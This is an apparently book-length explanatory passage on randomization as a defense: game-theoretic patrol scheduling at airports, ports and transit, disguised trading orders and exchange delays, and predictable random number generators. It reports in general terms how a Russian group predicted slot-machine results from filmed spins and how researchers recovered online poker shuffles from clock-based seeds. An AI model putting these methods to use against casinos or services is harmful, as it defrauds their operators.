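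$$U(t)=c_t\,U^{\text{covered}}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U^{\text{uncovered}}(t)$$

to the attacker, and the same formula with the police's numbers gives their side. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the attacker gets 30 if he succeeds and −10 if the target is covered. An attack is then worth $30-40c_t$ to him, and above 75 percent coverage he does better to stay home. This is how deterrence enters the model. The airport game includes "no attack" among the attacker's choices.

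### Several kinds of attacker

The police don't know which attacker they will face, so the *Bayesian* version of the game includes several types, each with its own payoffs and probability, say 20 percent for a well-financed terrorist group and 80 percent for an amateur. Every type sees the same patrol probabilities and picks its own best target. The police choose the patrol probabilities that give them the best average result across the types.

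Including several types of attacker makes the calculation much harder. For the dog patrols, the police wanted four types, each with eight choices (attack one of seven terminals or not attack). That gives $8^4=4{,}096$ combinations of responses to each of 784 possible police deployments. The older exact method converts the problem into a single game that lists all of these combinations.

The solver in ARMOR, DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver), keeps the types separate. It maximizes the police's average payoff,

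$$\sum_l p^l\sum_i\sum_j R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,q^l_j.$$

Here $x_i$ is the probability of deployment $i$, $p^l$ is the probability of attacker type $l$, and $R^l_{ij}$ is what the police get if that type attacks target $j$ during deployment $i$. The variable $q^l_j$ is 1 for the target that type $l$ attacks and 0 for all others. To make sure that each type attacks its own best target, DOBSS adds a condition for every type and target:

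$$0\le a^l-\sum_i C^l_{ij}\,x_i\le (1-q^l_j)\,M.$$

The sum is type $l$'s expected payoff from attacking target $j$, and $M$ is a very large number. The left inequality makes $a^l$ at least as large as the payoff from any target. At the target with $q^l_j=1$, the right side is zero, so the payoff there must equal $a^l$, and no other target can give a higher payoff. At the other targets, $M$ is large enough that the right inequality has no effect.

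DOBSS then replaces each product $x_i q^l_j$ with a single variable so that standard optimization software can solve the problem. On the airport's dog-patrol game, DOBSS solved the version with four attacker types in 80 seconds, while the older method could not finish the version with three types in 20 minutes.

Passenger numbers change the payoffs, so ARMOR solves a new game for each time slot and then draws a deployment at random. Officers see only a spreadsheet with the resulting schedule.

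### Air marshals and their travel

The Federal Air Marshal Service places undercover officers on flights to and from the United States. In October 2009 it began a trial of IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), which the same university group built to assign marshals to international flights. The basic game is the same, but there are thousands of marshals and far more targets. Marshals also can't be moved as freely as checkpoints, because a marshal in New York can't board a plane in Los Angeles, and each has to fly a tour that ends back home.

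These constraints limit which probabilities are possible. In an example from Jain and colleagues, one marshal has three flights to protect, and the only legal tours cover flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. The marshal can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each, but then he is on flight 2 every time, even if nobody would want to attack it.

ERASER-C, the solver for IRIS, works with the probability that each flight has a marshal on board, because there are too many possible assignments of marshals to flights to list. These probabilities are enough because the result of an attack depends only on whether the attacked flight is covered. The solver then makes sure that legal tours can produce them. In tests with real flight data and up to 500 marshals, it produced a week's schedule in less than 15 minutes.

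IRIS needed four payoffs for each flight, and one week's test data contained 2,571 flights, so entering the payoffs directly would have meant 10,284 numbers. The designers instead had experts rate general attributes of flights, and IRIS computed the payoffs from 114 entries. The drawback is that a mistake about one attribute affects every flight that shares it.

### When officers change the schedule

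ARMOR lets police force or forbid a checkpoint when they have information that the program lacks, such as a tip about a particular road, but each change can make the schedule more predictable. Pita and colleagues describe a case with three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints. The program picks A and B with probability 70 percent, and each of the other two pairs with probability 15 percent. If an officer forbids checkpoints on C, the checkpoints are always on A and B, and the schedule is no longer random.

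ARMOR warns officers who force an unlikely checkpoint or forbid a likely one, but doesn't stop them. Officers can also ask for a new random draw. Someone who did this whenever a checkpoint came up on the same road twice in a row would bring back the old habit of avoiding repeats, even though the program generated every schedule. This seems to have been a small problem in practice. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that the police rarely used their power to change schedules, but that having it was important for winning their trust.

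Officers also disliked an early version that planned each dog team's movements in detail, and preferred one that left them free to respond to events. The group met the same objection when it built PROTECT, a program that schedules Coast Guard boat patrols. Its first design let boats go from almost any target to any other, which required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets and seemed to the Coast Guard like micromanagement. The version that went into service in Boston in April 2011 groups nearby targets into areas and leaves more decisions to the crews, according to An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*.

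### Wrong payoffs and careless attackers

A patrol schedule works less well when the damage estimates behind it are wrong. Suppose an attack on the small terminal would do 4 units of damage, not the estimated 2. If the police still guard the large terminal 5/7 of the time, an attack on the small one would do 2.86 units of damage on average. With the correct estimate, they could have limited the average damage to 2.22.

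Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the payoffs can change the optimal schedule arbitrarily. They also report a somewhat reassuring test, in which they multiplied all of the police's losses from successful attacks by four. ARMOR's probabilities stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But the test is mild because it keeps the losses in the same proportion to one another, and errors in the relative value of targets matter much more. In the two-terminal example, multiplying both losses by four also leaves the best mix at 5/7.

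ARMOR and IRIS also assume that the attacker knows the probabilities and always picks his best target. But learning the probabilities takes time. In one two-week comparison at the airport, the police never used checkpoint 4 in the first week but used it 14 percent of the time in the second, so someone who had watched only the first week could have wrongly concluded that it was never used. Even people who know the probabilities may not pick their best target.

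PROTECT allows for this with a model called *quantal response*, in which the attacker is more likely to choose a better target but doesn't always choose the best one. In its usual form, the probability of attacking target $t$ is

$$q_t=\frac{e^{\lambda U(t)}}{\sum_s e^{\lambda U(s)}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ describes how carefully the attacker chooses. At zero he picks at random, and at very high values he nearly always picks the best target. With $\lambda=1$ in the two-terminal example, the police should guard the large terminal about 78 percent of the time instead of 71 percent. The small terminal then becomes the better target, but the attacker sometimes tries the large one anyway, and the expected loss falls from 1.43 to 1.38. The police accept some risk for this gain, like a poker player who leaves equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent, because the same mix loses 1.56 against an attacker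 who always picks the best target.

An and colleagues ran simulations in which they added errors to the payoffs, to what the attacker observes, and to how crews carry out the patrols. They report that PROTECT performed better under these errors than a model that assumes perfectly rational attackers. Unlike ARMOR and IRIS, PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum. An and colleagues chose this so that the Coast Guard would not have to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately.

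### Testing the schedules

The easiest way to test patrol schedules is to score them with the model itself. Jain and colleagues compared ARMOR's dog patrols with uniform ones, which send dogs to every terminal equally often. Three dogs on optimized schedules averaged a score of 1.11, while six dogs on uniform schedules averaged −1.47. In the largest air-marshal test, which used flight data and invented payoffs, uniform schedules scored 81 percent as much as optimized ones.

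Optimized schedules were bound to win these comparisons because the simulation scored them against the same kind of attacker that the solver had optimized them for. Only the size of their advantage is informative, and that depends on the estimated payoffs.

Jain and colleagues also simulated an attacker who watched for up to 100 days, looking for simple patterns in which of five roads had the police's daily checkpoint. The optimized schedule did better than a fixed cycle, and better than a random schedule that never used the same road two days running. That random schedule used every road equally often, regardless of how much each one mattered, and its ban on repeats made the next day's checkpoint easier to predict.

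Experiments with people avoid some of this circularity. Taylor and colleagues describe a computer game in which paid subjects tried to steal treasure that pirates guarded, a disguised version of an attack on an airport terminal. The experimenters varied the payoffs and how much the subjects could observe, from nothing to the exact probabilities the guards used. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform ones in every condition, often by a wide margin. Schedules that exploited the subjects' typical mistakes did even better against some subjects. This is good evidence that the method can work against opponents who aren't perfectly rational, though people playing for money in a laboratory may not choose as terrorists do.

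Jain and colleagues caution against reading much into the airport's own records of what police found under ARMOR. Officers found 30 drug offenses in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before ARMOR. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints turned up firearms, including one car with 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. But a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at a time, and they now moved them during the day. Either change could have raised the count even without game-theoretic scheduling.

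Experts viewed the schedules favorably. Israeli transportation security specialists called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defenses, and the air marshals went ahead with their pilot after an internal review whose details they kept secret. Expert review can catch obvious flaws, but it doesn't show how much the schedules reduce risk.

A more demanding test would use a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker against the real defenses. Taylor and colleagues considered one for the airport but noted that it would be expensive and could endanger the officers and the team. In Boston, the Coast Guard had a team of mock attackers compare its patrols before and after it adopted PROTECT. The Coast Guard called the Boston deployment a success and began testing the program in New York. Sinha (2015) reports in *Physical security to cybersecurity* that PROTECT later spread to Houston, Los Angeles and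 other ports.

### Why deterrence is hard to measure

A patrol's main benefit may be deterring attacks. Measuring that benefit requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrol, and attacks on any one airport are too rare for a before-and-after comparison. If terrorists attacked an unprotected airport once every 20 years on average, there would still be about an 86 percent chance of no attack in any three-year period. So a few years without an attack after a program starts are almost no evidence of whether it works.

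Switching the randomized patrols on and off would give a cleaner comparison, but it would mean deliberately giving travelers what the police believe is worse protection. The comparison might also fail, because attackers respond to what they have seen over months. Arrests are an ambiguous measure too, because they would fall if the checkpoints worked and people carrying guns learned to avoid the airport.

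Deterring an attack in one place may also shift it to another. Taylor and colleagues count the Los Angeles program as successful if an attacker chooses a different target, since its purpose is to protect that airport. A government responsible for every airport might not consider that a success.

Researchers can learn more about randomized patrols where offenses are common, as fare evasion is on the Los Angeles Metro. The sheriff's department began trials of randomized fare inspections there in 2012. *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) deliberately simplified these patrols so that officers could carry them out. But officers still fell behind schedule whenever they stopped to make an arrest or help someone, so a later version put the plan on a smartphone and updated it after each delay.

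*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) tested that version for 21 days. The schedules it was compared with were also random, but officers could improve them using their knowledge of current conditions. The game-theoretic schedules still did significantly better. This is stronger evidence than the airport's arrest counts because the test directly compared the two methods against real offenders. Since both kinds of schedule were random, the result shows the value of well-chosen weights and of plans that still work after interruptions.

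The same researchers compared their program's counterterrorism schedules with human-made ones in a 12-hour exercise, in which 80 officers in 14 teams patrolled ten stations. Security experts rated the program's schedules at least as good as the human-made ones. The exercise could not test whether the schedules deter terrorists, so the result again rests on expert judgment.

Fare evasion is frequent enough for researchers to see deterrence in the data. *Deterrence and fare evasion* (2010) cites studies from Vancouver's ferries, Dutch public transport and several large European cities in which more ticket checks were associated with less evasion. Those studies are about how often inspectors check and don't show how much making the checks unpredictable helps. Poaching is also a repeated offense, so it may offer another chance to find out. Rangers in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park tested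 PAWS, a game-theoretic patrol program, in April 2014.

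## Trading: disguised orders and random delays

Airports see too few attacks to show whether unpredictable patrols work. In financial markets, opponents are plentiful, and an automated trader that follows a predictable rule can lose money to anyone who works out the rule.

Two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, exploited a trading program run by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. The program traded shares automatically on the Oslo Stock Exchange and adjusted its prices in response to other people's trades. According to TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, it didn't distinguish between large and small trades. The men could therefore push its price up in rarely traded shares by buying smaller and smaller lots, and then sell their shares at a profit. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*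 places the episode between November 2007 and March 2008.

An invented example shows how costly it can be to ignore the size of orders. Suppose a program sells shares at 100 kroner and buys them at 99, and raises both prices by half a krone after every purchase. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 and then makes ten more purchases of 10 shares each. He has paid 110,275 kroner for 1,100 shares, and he can sell them back to the program at 104.50 each, for a profit of 4,675 kroner. If the program had raised its prices by half a krone per 1,000 shares, the ten small purchases would have raised them by only 0.05 kroner, and he would have lost money.

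Randomness would not have fixed this flaw. If the program had raised its prices by a random amount averaging half a krone, the trader would still have made the same average profit.

Information Age reports that Larsen and Veiby found the pattern independently, and quotes Larsen calling the system "fairly obvious". They made about 50,000 dollars. In 2010 a court convicted them of market manipulation, gave them suspended jail sentences of 90 and 120 days, and fined them a total of about 47,000 dollars. Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* reports that they won an appeal, the prosecutors appealed that ruling, and Norway's Supreme Court cleared both men. According to AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, two expert witnesses had testified that what the men did was common market practice. So the owner of a predictable program can't rely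 on the courts for protection, at least in Norway.

### Why large orders leak information

A fund that placed an order to buy 50,000 shares all at once would push the price up, because it would use up the cheapest offers and have to pay more for the rest. Brokers therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small pieces and trade them over minutes or days.

But a regular pattern of small orders is easy to recognize. Yang and Zhu (2016), in *Back-Running*, give the example of an algorithm that divides 50,000 shares into 500 orders of 100 and sends one every second. Another program can detect the pattern after a few orders, infer that a large buyer is placing them, and buy shares before the price rises further. The fund then pays more for the rest of its order.

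Yang and Zhu call this *back-running*, because the rival learns from trades that have already happened. It differs from *front-running* in the original sense, in which a broker illegally trades on his own account before filling a customer's order. Back-running uses no stolen information and is generally legal in the United States.

The fund can make the pattern harder to see by varying the size and timing of the pieces. Its algorithm might replace the steady 100 shares every second with orders of random size, between 50 and 150 shares, and wait a random time of up to two seconds between them. On average it still buys 100 shares a second and finishes at about the same time.

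Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, built three measures of how predictably large orders were split in real markets, and found that more predictable orders had higher execution costs. Predictable orders might cost more for other reasons, such as a broker using simple algorithms for difficult trades. But Sağlam also found that the link between predictability and cost weakened when anticipating orders became harder, for example after American regulators banned a form of unsupervised market access. That makes it more likely that back-running explains at least part of the extra cost.

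*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) examines how high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, respond to large orders. It combines data on these firms with records of 801,341 small trades by four institutional investors. The data cover Swedish shares from January 2011 to March 2013. When an institution began buying, some of the firms first sold to it. If the order went on for long, they switched to buying alongside it, as one would expect if they had worked out what the institution was doing.

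None of these studies assigned orders at random to regular and irregular schedules, which would be the direct test. Brokers could run such a trial, but they treat their execution algorithms as trade secrets, and none seems to have published one. There also seems to be no public live-market test of randomization as a defense for newer trading agents that learn from experience or use language models.

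Irregular timing also can't protect an order if someone leaks information about it. In the published version of their paper, Yang and Zhu (2020) cite evidence that brokers sometimes tell their best clients about other customers' informed trades. A fund whose broker does this would benefit more from changing brokers than from improving its trading schedule.

### Adding noise on purpose

Varying the timing of a split order's pieces hides that they belong together. A trader who also wants to hide her private information may have to randomize how much she buys, or even whether she buys or sells.

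*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) analyzes an insider who has to disclose each trade after making it. It builds on a standard model by Albert Kyle, in which the insider knows what a share is really worth. *Noise traders* buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value, and a *market maker* sees only everyone's combined order and sets the price at his best estimate of the value. Without disclosure, the noise traders' orders partly hide the insider's. With disclosure, an insider who followed a fixed rule, such as buying 100 shares for every dollar the share was underpriced, would reveal the exact value with her first trade. The market maker would then set the price at that value, and she could earn nothing more.

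To avoid this, she adds a random amount to her order. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, gives formulas for a more general model that includes this one, and we can use them to work through an example with two rounds of trading. Suppose the price starts at 100 dollars, the true value typically differs from it by about 10 dollars (the standard deviation), and the noise traders' combined order in each round has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares.

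Let $d$ be the difference between the true value and 100 dollars, and let $x$ be the number of shares the insider buys in the first round. Her purchase raises the price by $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is about 0.0035 dollars per share, so she expects to earn

$$x(d-\lambda x).$$

She then discloses the trade, and the market maker moves the price to $100+2\lambda x$. In the second round she has no reason to hide anything, because there is no later round to protect. Her best order earns

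$$\frac{(d-2\lambda x)^2}{4\lambda}.$$

Adding the two profits gives

$$x(d-\lambda x)+\frac{(d-2\lambda x)^2}{4\lambda}=\frac{d^2}{4\lambda}.$$

The first order, $x$, cancels out, so at these prices the insider earns the same total whatever she does in the first round, just as a kicker at equilibrium scores equally often with either shot. If the share is worth 110 dollars, she expects to earn about 7,071 dollars. She could even start by selling 500 shares, losing about 5,900 dollars, and then earn about 13,000 dollars by buying at a lower price.

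The prices stay in equilibrium only if she adds the right amount of noise. In this example, she buys 70.7 shares for each dollar of $d$, plus a random number with a standard deviation of 707 shares. Half the variance of her first order is noise, so the market maker moves the price only half as far as he would if her order revealed the value. When the share is worth 110 dollars, she sells about 16 percent of the time in the first round.

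Yang and Zhu point out that a trader who sells a share they know to be underpriced, then buys it back more cheaply, may just be following a strategy for hiding information, even though the trades look like market manipulation. Regulators may therefore be unable to tell the trader's purpose from the trades alone.

Noise restores only part of what the insider loses through disclosure. Averaged over all possible values, she earns about 8,800 dollars without disclosure and 7,100 with disclosure and noise, a loss of 19 percent. But if she had to follow a fixed rule that the market maker knew, she would earn at most 5,000.

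Insiders don't always benefit from adding noise. Yan and colleagues model an insider who receives new information over time and find that she randomizes only if she expects to learn less later. In the two-round case, she adds noise only if what she learns first is more important (has a larger variance) than what she will learn before the second round. Otherwise she does better to use all her information at once, because she will soon have new information to trade on.

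### When rivals can partly see the order

Everyone can see an insider's trade once it is disclosed, but a fund's rivals usually have only a rough idea of its orders. Yang and Zhu add such rivals, called back-runners, to Kyle's model. After the first round, each back-runner sees the fund's order with some error, then trades alongside the fund in the second round.

The fund should randomize only if rivals can see its order clearly enough. With one back-runner and equal noise trading in both rounds, the rival's error in estimating the order must be less than about 17.5 percent of the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders, or about 175 shares in the example above. If the error is larger, it already protects the fund, which then uses a fixed rule but trades less aggressively in the first round.

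With ten back-runners, the limit rises to about 1,200 shares, according to the formula in the published paper. Many imprecise observers can therefore make randomization worthwhile when one alone would not. More noise trading in the second round also raises the limit, because the fund then has larger future profits to protect.

The table applies the formulas to the two-round example. It assumes that anyone who sees the first order sees it perfectly.

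| Who sees the first order | Noise as a share of its variance | Informed trader's average profit (dollars) | Loss compared with no leak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 0% | 8,800 | – |
| Everybody | 50% | 7,100 | 19% |
| One back-runner | 8% | 6,500 | 26% |
| Ten back-runners | 45% | 6,800 | 22% |

A single back-runner hurts the fund more than public disclosure does. Disclosure moves the price at once, so no rival can profit from the news, but a lone back-runner keeps the news to himself and takes part of the second-round profit. Ten back-runners compete with one another for that profit, and the fund's noise misleads all of them.

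Yang and Zhu also found that when there are enough back-runners, giving them more accurate information can lower their profits and raise the fund's. The fund responds by adding more noise, and since only the fund knows how much of its order was noise, it can profit from the back-runners' mistakes.

These results assume a very simple market with two rounds and traders who all know the rules. Yang and Zhu could not solve a version with many rounds. Real markets also have many participants with different aims, so a fund that randomizes at equilibrium rates has no guarantee like the penalty kicker's. The model gives a reason to randomize, but a broker couldn't use it to calculate how much noise to add to a real order.

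### Random delays on a stock exchange

An exchange can also do the randomizing for its traders. In September 2015, TSX Alpha, a Canadian stock exchange, began delaying orders by a random one to three milliseconds if they would trade immediately against a posted price. Traders who had posted those prices could still change or cancel them without delay if they used a special order type with a minimum size.

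The delay was meant to protect these traders from *latency arbitrage*. When a share's price changes on one exchange, prices elsewhere are briefly out of date, and a very fast trader can buy at the old price before the seller corrects it. A delay gives the seller time to do so.

But the same delay also affects an investor who isn't trying to exploit old prices. Suppose she wants 3,000 shares and finds 1,000 on offer at each of three exchanges, one of them Alpha. If her orders reach the other two exchanges first, traders on Alpha can see those purchases and withdraw their offers before her third order gets through. Her broker's software can hold back the other two orders so that all three arrive together if the delay is fixed, but not if it is random. If all delays between one and three milliseconds are equally likely, its best option is to hold the other orders back by two milliseconds, and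 all three then arrive within a tenth of a millisecond of one another only one time in ten.

Researchers disagree about how much this harmed the wider market. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that Alpha's delay increased the profits of fast traders who posted prices there, but harmed those who posted prices elsewhere and reduced the quality of the market as a whole. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues (2016) reported that market-wide trading costs rose for investors who accepted posted prices. But Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada working paper, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign affected market-wide trading costs. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) contrasts the two studies and calls the evidence mixed.

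Neither study isolates the effect of randomness, because Alpha introduced the delay and a new fee structure together. Market-wide effects would also be hard to detect, since Alpha handled only about 5.4 percent of trading in the period Markets Media describes.

Better evidence on the randomness came in July 2023, when Alpha replaced the random delay with a fixed one of one millisecond. Its owner had concluded that the random delay protected posted prices but made it too hard for investors to reach all the shares on offer. TSX (2023) compared trading before and after the change:

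| Measure | Random delay, 1–3 ms | Fixed delay, 1 ms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Available shares that institutional orders obtained | 75% | 87% |
| Available shares that retail orders obtained | 86% | 91% |
| Median gap between buying and selling price, shares over 1 dollar | 1.53% | 1.47% |
| Median gap, shares under 1 dollar | 14.52% | 14.60% |
| Alpha's share of the volume on offer at the best price, shares over 1 dollar | 11.7% | 10.5% |
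| The same, shares under 1 dollar | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| Alpha's share of Canadian trading | 7.2% | 7.8% |

Under the random delay, institutional investors missed a quarter of the shares that were available when their orders reached Alpha. Switching to a fixed delay roughly halved that loss. Traders who posted prices did somewhat worse after the switch, because prices moved against them more often just after a trade. They also offered a smaller share of the market's best-priced volume. So the random delay had been protecting these traders, partly to the detriment of the investors on the other side.

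TSX had an interest in presenting the change as a success, and its comparison has no control group. The average delay also fell, probably from about two milliseconds to one, so the shorter wait may explain some of the improvement. Still, brokers should complete more orders when they can time them precisely, and the increase is large enough that removing the randomness probably explains much of it.

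### Delaying everyone equally

Alpha's delay favored one side because traders could cancel their offers without waiting. An exchange could instead delay every message at random, including cancellations, which would make being slightly faster worth much less. If two traders race for the same offer and one is a tenth of a millisecond faster, separate random delays of one to three milliseconds would let the slower one win about 45 percent of the time.

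Some currency-trading platforms have used random pauses to reduce the value of small speed advantages, but there seem to be no public measurements of how those pauses affected trading costs or who gained from them.

A trader can also respond to a random delay by sending the same order many times. If each copy gets its own delay, then about 91 percent of the time a trader who sends ten copies will beat an equally fast rival who sends one. To prevent this, the platform has to give all of a trader's copies the same delay or make extra messages expensive.

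## Slot machines and online poker: random numbers that were predicted

Poker programs, patrol schedules and random delays all need random numbers that the opponent can't predict. At some casinos and poker sites, the games produced results in roughly the right proportions, but outsiders could work out what was coming next.

A program can't create randomness by calculation alone, because the same instructions always give the same result from the same starting point. Most programs instead use a *pseudorandom number generator*, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value, the *seed*.

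### A generator small enough to follow by hand

Take a generator that stores a number from 0 to 99, its *state*. At each step it multiplies the state by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits:

$$x_{n+1}=(21\,x_n+7)\bmod 100.$$

The generator then outputs only the tens digit of its state. With a seed of 42, the first calculation gives 889, so the new state is 89 and the output is 8. The second gives 1,876, so the new state is 76 and the output is 7.

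| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 89 | 76 | 03 | 70 | 77 | 24 | 11 | 38 | 05 | 12 |
| Digit shown | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The generator goes through all 100 states before it repeats, so it shows every digit exactly ten times in a full cycle and would pass a test that counts digits. It would fail a stricter test that checks which digits follow which, because an 8 is never followed by a 4 or a 6, but larger generators of the same kind pass many stricter tests.

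Suppose an observer knows the formula but not the seed. When he sees an 8, he knows the state is between 80 and 89. If a 7 comes next, only 84 and 89 fit, because they lead to 71 and 76. If the third digit is 0, the state must have been 89, because 84 would have led to 71 and then 98, which gives a 9. He can now calculate every later digit, and with this generator three digits are always enough to do so.

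Suppose a slot machine used these digits, charged one coin per spin and paid nine coins for a 7. Ordinary players would get back 90 percent of what they bet. But if the generator kept running between spins and the machine used whatever digit was current when the player pressed the button, someone who knew the state could wait for a 7 and win eight coins every time.

A sequence can be *statistically random*, with every result and pattern about as common as it should be, and still be predictable to someone who knows the method that generated it and has seen earlier results. Statistical randomness is enough for fair odds, but a defense also has to be unpredictable.

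### The slot machines from Russia

A mathematician in St. Petersburg built a business on this difference. WIRED's *Meet Alex, the Russian Casino Hacker Who Makes Millions Targeting Slot Machines* (2017) gives only his first name and relies partly on his own account, though the reporter checked some of it against legal documents and with people who knew the operation. Alex says he first studied a generator when a Russian casino hired him to lower the payout on machines made by the Austrian company Novomatic from 90 percent of the money they took in to 50 percent. In 2008 he hired a small staff to beat Novomatic machines in eastern Europe.

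Russia outlawed most of its casinos the next year, and their owners sold off the equipment. Alex got hold of a Mark VI, a popular machine from the Australian company Aristocrat, and worked out the random number generators in many of its games. More than 100,000 of these machines were still in casinos in 2017.

Each machine in a casino was at a different point in its sequence, so even someone who knew the formula had to watch a machine before predicting its results. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes an earlier WIRED account of the method in *Predicting a Slot Machine's PRNG* (2017).

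1. An agent in the casino films about two dozen spins with a phone and uploads the video.
2. Staff in St. Petersburg use the video and the formula to work out the machine's pattern.
3. They send a list of times to an app on the agent's phone.
4. The phone vibrates about 0.25 seconds before each moment to press the button, which is roughly how long a person takes to react.

Two dozen spins contain more than enough information to identify the generator's state. If a machine has three reels with 32 positions each, a spin can end in 32,768 ways, and five spins in more than $10^{22}$ ways. A generator with a 64-bit state has only about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible states, so the results of five spins would usually match only one of them. Finding that state quickly is hard, but it is much easier if the generator uses a simple formula.

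The timed presses didn't always win, and the agent's timing was probably the least reliable part of the system. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes guidance from Nevada's gaming regulator that a generator should advance at least 100 times a second. At 100 steps a second, each number lasts a hundredth of a second, so an agent who presses slightly late gets a different one. At 100,000 steps a second, the same small delay would skip thousands of numbers, and knowing the generator's state would hardly help. Another reader suggested speeding up the generator for this reason. That might have been an inexpensive defense, although the speed of the Mark VI's generator doesn't seem to be public.

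### What the group won and how it was caught

Willy Allison, a casino security consultant who had followed the group for years, told WIRED that an agent typically won more than $10,000 a day and that a team of four could win over $250,000 a week. Agents tried to keep their winnings below $1,000 per machine to avoid attention. Riverfront Times' *How St. Louis Casinos Busted a Russian Crime Ring Targeting Slot Machines* (2017) gives a lower estimate from the federal prosecutor, Richard Callahan, of about $100,000 a trip over 15 to 20 trips, or $1.5 million to $2 million for the agents in the American case.

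In June 2014, the Lumiere Place casino in St. Louis noticed that several of its Mark VI slot machines had paid out far more than expected, but nobody yet understood how. Surveillance video showed a man holding his phone close to the screen, leaving, and coming back to play. He held his finger over the spin button for long stretches and then suddenly pressed it. He won just over $21,000 in two days.

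He returned in December with three other men, and security staff at another casino recognized them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Nationals Indicted On Fraud Charges* accuses them of cheating at least ten casinos in Missouri, California and Illinois. Three pleaded guilty and received two-year sentences. The court dismissed the case against the fourth, who, according to WIRED, had cooperated with the FBI. Callahan attributed the dismissal to a lack of evidence that the man had physically taken part.

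The scheme continued after the arrests. Fountain (2017) reports for NPR that police in Singapore arrested six people in 2016 for using phones to cheat at slot machines. In 2017, American prosecutors charged a New York group that, according to Card Player, had allegedly used similar devices in Atlantic City and Philadelphia. Alex told WIRED that this group was his customer, so he may have been selling the method as well as using it.

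Alex argued that his agents never tampered with a machine and only made better predictions than other players. The Norwegian day traders who beat Timber Hill's program did something similar and won in court. WIRED reports that the method isn't technically illegal in many places, and guards there who catch an agent usually just take his winnings and ban him.

### Why the old machines stayed

Novomatic warned its customers in 2011 that outsiders had broken some of its random number generators. Early in 2017, Aristocrat told WIRED that it had been unable to identify defects in the targeted games, according to an excerpt in Boing Boing (2017). By August it had acknowledged past cheating on a "handful" of old Mark VI games and urged casinos to replace them.

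Alex had meanwhile offered to stop his agents and help fix the flaws for a sum in the tens of millions, but Aristocrat refused. Alex also claimed to have broken a game on the Helix, a much newer machine, and sent the company a formula as proof. Aristocrat said it could not verify any cheat from what he sent.

David Ackley, a computer scientist who examined the formula for WIRED, recognized some of its constants, including 31415926, from the digits of pi. They also appeared in a 1988 program that simulated flight through stars. Its author had copied them from a well-known textbook by Donald Knuth. Alex may have invented the formula as a joke, but WIRED considers this improbable because Aristocrat's engineers would have spotted a fake at once. If the formula was genuine, part of the generator had been public for at least 36 years. A good generator stays unpredictable even when everyone knows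 its formula, so this alone would not be a flaw.

Aristocrat pointed out that regulators had approved every game. Their approval evidently didn't guarantee that outsiders could not predict the results.

Casinos had little reason to replace their old machines quickly, because accepting an occasional loss was cheaper. According to Boing Boing's excerpt, most casinos could not afford the newest machines, whose generators use encryption, and the old ones were still popular. Even 2 million dollars in losses, spread over 100,000 machines, is only 20 dollars per machine. Worldwide losses were surely higher, but they would have had to be many times higher to justify replacing every machine.

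Schneier thought the flaw was easy to avoid in a new design but doubted that anyone could easily reprogram the old machines. A reader who had worked on video lottery machines disagreed, saying every legal machine he had dealt with could be upgraded by swapping chips. Regulators might still have to review the change, and according to the Nevada guidance, reviewing a new device costs about $95,000 on average.

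### The poker site that published its shuffle

Aristocrat kept its generators secret, but PlanetPoker, an early online poker site, published its shuffling code to show that its games were fair. The code came from ASF Software, which supplied most online poker games at the time. Arkin, Hill and colleagues (1999), at the security company Reliable Software Technologies, read the code and found that they could work out every card in a hand.

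The code put the deck in a fixed order, set the generator's seed from the clock, and then swapped each card with one the generator picked. Anyone who knew the seed could repeat the shuffle exactly. Arkin and colleagues illustrate such a generator with the one supplied with Borland's programming tools, a larger version of the toy generator. It multiplies the state by 134,775,813, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by $2^{32}$. From a state of 12,345 it always moves to 1,655,067,934, and a request for a number from 0 to 51 then returns 20.

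The researchers needed to find the seed, and there were far fewer seeds than shuffles. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty of a random choice, and a choice among $2^n$ equally likely values has $n$ bits of entropy. A well-shuffled deck has about 226 bits, because 52 cards can be in $52!$ different orders. The seed could have at most 32 bits, and it had fewer because it was the number of milliseconds since midnight, and a day has only 86.4 million of them. By matching their clock to the server's, Arkin and colleagues narrowed the possible seeds to about 200,000.

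They identified the right one from five cards: the cheating player's own two and the first three shared cards. Five cards in a known order can come up in 311,875,200 ways, so one can estimate how many wrong shuffles would also match:

| What the attacker knows | Possible shuffles | Entropy (bits) | Wrong shuffles expected to match five cards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing, and the shuffle is truly random | $8\times10^{67}$ | 225.6 | $3\times10^{59}$ |
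| The seed has 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 32 | 14 |
| The seed is the time in milliseconds | 86.4 million | 26.4 | 0.3 |
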